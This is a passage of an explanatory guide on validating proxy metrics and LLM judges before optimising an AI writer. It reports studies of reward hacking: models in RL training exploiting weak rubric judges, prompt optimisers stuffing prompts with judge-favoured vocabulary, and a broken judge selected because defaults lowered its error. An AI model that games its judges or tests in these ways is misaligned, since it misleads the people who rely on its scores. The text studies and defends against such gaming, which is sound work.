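Formatting is a good candidate for ordinary code, which the earlier study used to check for links and Markdown and to count words. None of the five metrics directly measures length, although the brief set a limit of 300 words and the graders named excessive length as another common fault. A word limit is an easy guardrail to add.

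Only two of the five metrics would stay in the weighted sum, both with new rubrics. Two are too few for optimising a product writer, so the team would have to add criteria from the reviewers' own lists, such as whether the facts are right and whether the benefits follow from the features. All five original metrics could stay if the goal were instead to predict how the same two graders would rate more descriptions.

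### Keeping the review from becoming a search for a preferred result

A team that can drop metrics after seeing the scores can influence which system wins. Suppose two versions of a system are equally good, and a team compares them on five equally weighted metrics whose differences are independent noise. If the team keeps all five, its preferred version comes out ahead half the time. If it can drop up to two, it can put that version ahead about 87% of the time, and it will probably have a respectable reason for each deletion. Choosing the control variables gives a team similar influence over the result, as the different ranks for Claude 3 Opus show.

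*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that any developer may submit as many private variants as capacity allows, and that the score differences in one cited example were within the range of chance. Both sides can be right, because even when all developers have equal access to private testing, they still gain an advantage by reporting only their best result.

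The simplest protection is to write down, before the review starts, who will review, how many objections remove a metric, which controls are allowed, and what result on new labels would overturn a decision. The reviewers should not know which version of the system scores better on each metric. If these rules have to change later, the team should record the change and recompute the old scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a change of this kind to a metric of how reliably models use the command line. Arena explains the new definition, acknowledges that many models have moved, and promises to recalculate past scores.

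After removing a metric, the team has to refit the weights. Any replacement from the candidate list also has to go through expert review. Otherwise, the team could easily replace the rule against mentioning weaknesses with "positive tone", which could have much the same effect.

The last step is to test the revised set on labels that weren't used in fitting or review. A small sample will reveal only a large drop in performance. Suppose the old composite score correlates at 0.40 with the labels, the new one correlates at 0.35, and the two correlate at 0.9 with each other. With 80 fresh labels, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.09 either way. Detecting a loss of 0.05 four times out of five would take roughly 540 labels. A small team can therefore require that the revised set not do clearly worse, but it can't expect to prove that the review improved anything.

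The same two graders would again reward descriptions for leaving out weaknesses, so at least some of the new labels should come from people closer to the target, such as buyers who have read the product's warnings as well as its description.

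## Testing whether raising the metrics raises quality

A metric set can predict fresh labels well and still be unsafe to optimise against, as the "Order now" example showed. To test whether raising a metric improves the copy, a team has to change the system so that the metric rises, then ask people which descriptions are better without telling them which version each came from.

### When the metric rose and the target fell

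After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore looked likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths. It enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour; 755 took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. But according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia. The trial ended early, after an average of ten months.

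It took a comparison between patients who got the drugs and similar patients who didn't to expose the danger. Better records of who had extra beats and who died would not have exposed it. Even then, the result applied only to the kind of patient in the trial, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied it to heart conditions the trial had never covered. Likewise, a team that runs a pilot on descriptions of spare parts may learn little about descriptions of face creams.

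*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, both measures by which the company judged its progress. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the search results.

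Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. More queries per session often means that people are struggling. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main metric. (A chatbot team that counts messages per conversation has the same problem, because a confusing answer also produces more messages.)

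### The surrogate paradox

In statistics, a surrogate is a measure that stands in for the real outcome. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and improvement in the surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

This can happen because the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, as when a heart drug itself causes fatal rhythms, or because the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, such as a badly damaged heart. It can even happen when raising the surrogate helps in every case. Suppose a new prompt raises an assistant's clarity by two points on easy requests, where each point adds 0.1 to quality, and lowers it by one point on hard requests, where each point adds 1.0. With equal numbers of each, average clarity rises by 0.5 and average quality falls by 0.4. A team that looks only at averages would miss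 this, so it should also compare the versions on each kind of request.

*PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on checking proxy metrics, traces the formal treatment of surrogates to a set of criteria that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989. The central one is that, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment someone received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. A team can test for this by labelling outputs from both versions of its system and fitting

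label = *a* + *b* × composite score + *c* × version

where version is 0 for the old system and 1 for the new one. If *c* is close to zero, the composite score accounts for the whole change in people's ratings. If *c* is clearly negative, the score overrates the new version.

The composite score comes from a regression on the labels, so a rise in the score predicts a rise in approval. Suppose the score predicts that approval of the product descriptions will rise from 51% to 66%, but people then approve only 54%. With *b* at 1, *c* is −0.12, and the actual improvement is a fifth of the predicted one.

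### Judging a proxy by past experiments

Companies that run many A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product, can use past tests to check whether a quick measure is a good proxy for a long-term outcome. For each test, they compare the new version's effect on the quick measure with its effect on the long-term outcome. They can also combine several quick measures into a surrogate index, weighted to predict the long-term outcome.

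*PROXIMA* describes an evaluation of such an index on 200 Netflix tests with 1,098 test groups. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the results after 63 days in 95% of cases. When the index favoured launching a new version, the 63-day results supported that decision 79% of the time, so about one launch in five would have been a mistake by the company's own standard. This is a good record for a proxy, but establishing it required data from all 200 tests.

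A history like this can also make a bad proxy look good, because the same users supply both measurements. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, the proxy and the outcome both go up, even if the new version changed nothing. Across many tests,

observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the sampling errors

Suppose the true effects on the proxy and the outcome each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.2, so versions that raise the proxy tend to slightly harm the outcome. Suppose also that the sampling errors each have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.6, because keen users score high on both measures. The observed correlation is then (−0.2 + 0.6 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.44, which makes the proxy look decent.

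Analysts can remove the bias by estimating the effect on the proxy from one random half of the users and the effect on the outcome from the other half. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their covariance averages out to zero. The price is a noisier estimate. (*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) argues that the correlated error can still help to rank candidate proxies, which presumably requires that measures which move together among users also move together when the product changes.)

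Few teams that build AI systems have hundreds of past experiments, but a team that has kept its old prompts can treat each one as a small experiment. For each prompt, the team can score the responses to half of the requests with the metrics and have people rate the responses to the other half. With only a dozen prompts, this will give a rough answer about whether raising the metrics raises quality.

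### How optimisation exploits judges and rubrics

Research on language models first measured this problem with reward models. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained systems against a learned reward model and checked them with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for the true target. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising beyond a certain point lowered the gold score. Wahi (2026) adds in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an imperfect score need not lead to this. For example, a judge that gives every output one point too many does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

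LLM judges with rubrics have since taken over much of the reward model's role, and they have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, using reinforcement learning to raise its score from a single judge. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which often marks criteria as met when stronger models do not, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

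To measure the exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then calculated how many of these a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
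| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel considered about two in three newly credited criteria to be errors. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training.

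A third of the errors came from criteria with two requirements, where the judge gave credit when only one was met. A reviewer can prevent many of these errors by splitting such criteria in two.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems caused by an unbalanced rubric. After the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Listing everything an answer should leave out is much harder than listing what it should include. All these judges were models, so people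 still need to confirm which answers are better, although the panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

To measure how soon exploitation starts, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, and added 0.5 to its reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

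Six of their eight runs reached that point. The odds ratio in the table compares good and bad answers early in training. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in the good answers.

| Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
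| Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |

The more strongly a feature correlated with good answers, the sooner the model exploited it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it is worrying for metric selection because a regression on human labels favours features that correlate with good outputs. Spurious metrics with large positive weights may therefore be the ones a system learns to exploit first.

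Training with a flawed reward can leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained with a clean judge scored 47.4, and the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

Answers that exploit a metric don't always look strange. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that LLM judges without worked examples were easy to exploit on school mathematics problems. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, which a person skimming for odd phrasing would miss.

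#### Prompts instead of weights

Most teams with 80 labels will rewrite a prompt without changing the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automatic prompt optimisation for contract and code review. In one case, the optimiser added a standard preamble full of vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

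In another case, the system being optimised was a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was slightly closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ones, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the broken prompt, which only a human audit caught.

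A milder problem is that the gain shrinks on new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, an optimiser in which an LLM reads transcripts of the system's work, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used to choose among prompts, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics. Less than half of the gain carried over, and scores fell on 147 of the 500 tasks.

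Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to training questions, but these answers did not raise scores even on the questions they came from, so they do not explain the gap. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to picking the best of several prompts with a noisy judge and few tasks, which would produce a gap even with a sound metric.

### The airline-agent run

Ryan and colleagues also used GEPA to optimise their airline assistant. Their simple assistant solved an average of 60% of the 25 test tasks over five trials. They then optimised it twice on the other 25 tasks. One run used the benchmark's own check of whether each task had succeeded, which they call a verifiable reward. The other used only the three metrics that had passed the sign filter.

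| Version | Success on the 25 test tasks, five trials |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.60 |
| Optimised on the verifiable reward, 2,000 attempts | 0.680 ± 0.11 |
| Optimised on the AutoMetrics score, 2,000 attempts | 0.720 ± 0.06 |

Ryan and colleagues changed the assistant to raise its AutoMetrics scores, then checked the result on new tasks with a measure that was not part of the objective. This is the right kind of test, since a metric set consisting only of artefacts would have been unlikely to pass it. The result is the paper's best evidence that an AutoMetrics score can guide improvement.

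The results are too uncertain to support the paper's conclusion that AutoMetrics can "match or exceed" a verifiable reward. The difference between the two optimised versions is 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so the AutoMetrics version could be clearly better or clearly worse. Matching the verifiable reward would also show little, because that reward's own improvement over 0.60 is within its margin of error.

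The improvement from AutoMetrics is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), but it amounts to three more tasks out of 25. All five trials used the same 25 tasks, so the margin of error doesn't account for variation between tasks. If the gain per task has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess, a different set of 25 tasks could easily move the average gain by 0.12 in either direction.

The run also doesn't show that each metric is sound. An evasive assistant could satisfy the rubric for transfers to human staff, for example, and a bad metric like that could have gone unnoticed alongside two good ones. No person judged the conversations, either. Improvement was measured against the same kind of benchmark answer key that the metrics had learned to predict, and that kind of key is known to be faulty on many of these tasks.

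### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some systems improve whatever the reward, so even a large and certain improvement would not show that the choice of reward caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with right answers. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

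| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

A team that trained with the coin-toss reward and saw accuracy rise by 21 points would have been wrong to conclude that the reward measured mathematical skill.

Shao and colleagues propose that the training brought out an ability the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. They attribute this to clipping, a step in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and, as a side effect, favours whatever the model already tends to do. Llama and OLMo models,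 which lacked the useful habit of reasoning with code, mostly improved little or got worse.

The explanation remains in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two other possibilities. The model may have seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Or the effect may depend on how strong a model is to begin with. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, the gains from rewards other than correct answers ranged only from −0.4 to 4.5 points. More recent evidence, however, counts against the effect being peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model on random strings of text with coin-toss rewards, and found that the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with instructions for solving maths problems. The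 same pattern appeared in a Llama model.

The clipping explanation doesn't apply to prompt optimisation, which leaves the weights unchanged. But a prompt can also bring out abilities that a model already has, even by accident. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the same Qwen model's accuracy by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised this model's accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. An optimiser that tries several prompts could therefore find a better one without much help from the metrics.

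*TR-ICRL* (2026) comes closer to the case by giving a model messages about its reward within the conversation, without training it. The model did worse with false messages than with real ones, but better than with none, perhaps because telling a model it is wrong on a hard question makes it reconsider.

Lumer and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. When they replaced GEPA's detailed feedback with a single overall score, the optimised prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompt. So prompt optimisation does not always produce gains, and the content of the feedback matters. A fair test of AutoMetrics would need another run in which GEPA gets the same 2,000 attempts but randomly shuffled scores. The LLM that rewrites the prompt might still improve it by reading the transcripts and noticing, for example, that the assistant keeps forgetting the refund policy. Ryan and colleagues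 did not run this control, so we don't know how much of the 12-point gain came from the metrics.

### A pilot, step by step

The pilot proposed below combines precautions from these studies. Suppose a team wants to optimise its product writer against a revised metric set.

It first sets aside products that were not used to create the metrics and will not be used in the optimisation, preferably whole categories of them. It also spends an hour improving the current prompt by hand. In a critique of several reinforcement-learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that some reported gains depend on understated baselines, and that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

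The team can run a small test before optimising for the composite score. It generates 16 descriptions of each product, picks the one with the highest score, and has people compare it with one chosen at random from the 16. If people don't prefer the highest-scoring description, there is little point in going on. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test can only reveal tricks the writer already uses to raise the score without improving the description. A trick that occurs in 1% of descriptions has a 15% chance of appearing among 16.

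The team then runs the optimiser briefly, aiming for a modest rise in the composite score, and saves every prompt. It does a second run of the same length with the scores and the judges' comments shuffled among the descriptions.

During both runs it tracks some metrics that the optimiser never receives. These could include a word count, a check of the facts against the product data, and the same rubrics applied by a stronger judge from another company. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge in this way every 20 training steps and calculates the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the stronger judge marks as unsatisfied. A judge that always scores a little too high shifts this fraction by a constant amount, so the warning sign is a rising fraction. But if both judges give higher scores to markdown, comparing them won't show that the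 writer is overusing it.

The team has to set its stopping rule before the run starts. A reasonable rule is to stop when the composite score has risen at two checkpoints in a row while the second judge's score has not, and to go back to the last prompt before those two checkpoints. The team should not use its human raters to decide when to stop. If it asked them after every checkpoint and stopped at the first good result, it would often get one by chance.

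The raters come in at the end. They see two descriptions of the same product in random order, without labels or scores, and say which is better or that they can't tell. Some should be buyers, and none should know what the metrics reward. The number of comparisons needed depends on how strong the preference is:

| True preference for the new version | Products needed to detect it four times out of five |
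|---|---|
| 60% | About 194 |
| 65% | About 85 |
| 70% | About 47 |

Automatic tests with very few cases have the same limits. In Wahi's field report, most held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

Someone also has to read the new prompt and the 20 or so highest-scoring descriptions, and look up the facts in each description. Reading the prompt is the quickest way to find a preamble of favourite words or a list of memorised answers. The effects of a fault in the metrics should be most concentrated in the highest-scoring descriptions.

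The team can then compare the score with the raters' verdict:

| Composite score | Blind comparison | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | People prefer the new version, and prefer it to the one from the shuffled run | Use the metric set, up to about the score reached in the pilot |
| Rises | People prefer the new version, but like the one from the shuffled run just as much | Keep the better prompt, and treat the metrics as untested |
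| Rises | No clear preference | Test the metrics one at a time |
| Rises | People prefer the old version | Go back to the old prompt and look for the metric responsible |
| Does not rise | Any | Run the optimiser for longer, since nothing has tested the metrics yet |

The team can test one metric at a time without an optimiser. It adds an instruction that asks for more of a single quality, such as a stronger call to action, confirms that the metric goes up, and repeats the blind comparison. Testing five metrics on 85 products each takes 425 comparisons, perhaps two or three days of work for one rater. This is the most direct way to catch a metric that goes up when the text adds a phrase like "Order now" but doesn't get better.

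A new version also has to stay within the limits on its guardrail metrics, however much people like it. In an advertising test that Bing describes on its blog, extra links raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement. The team had committed in advance to raising revenue without harming engagement.

### Monitoring after the pilot

A successful pilot is evidence only for the range of scores it reached. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so a pilot that ended at step 300 would have missed three of the six cases. If a pilot raised predicted approval by 15 points, a later run expected to raise it by 40 needs its own pilot.

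Ryan and colleagues advise teams that optimise against metrics to keep monitoring both the metrics' feedback and the improvement. The most useful number to follow is the gap between the ratings the composite score predicts and those people give a random sample of recent outputs. With 50 ratings a week, the weekly approval rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and pooling four weeks of ratings halves it. A sudden collapse will be obvious within days, but a slow drift may take a month or two to detect.

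The sample should be random, with a few of the highest-scoring outputs added and counted separately. The team should repeat at least the blind comparison when it changes the model that writes the descriptions, the model behind a judge, or the kind of product it sells, since any of these can change which qualities raise the score.

Some harm appears too late for any rating to capture. A buyer may approve of a face-cream description that leaves out the warning about clogged pores, then return the cream three weeks later. Returns and complaints are too slow and too rare to optimise against, but a team can compare them between customers who saw the old descriptions and those who saw the new ones if it keeps showing the old version to a small random group after launch.
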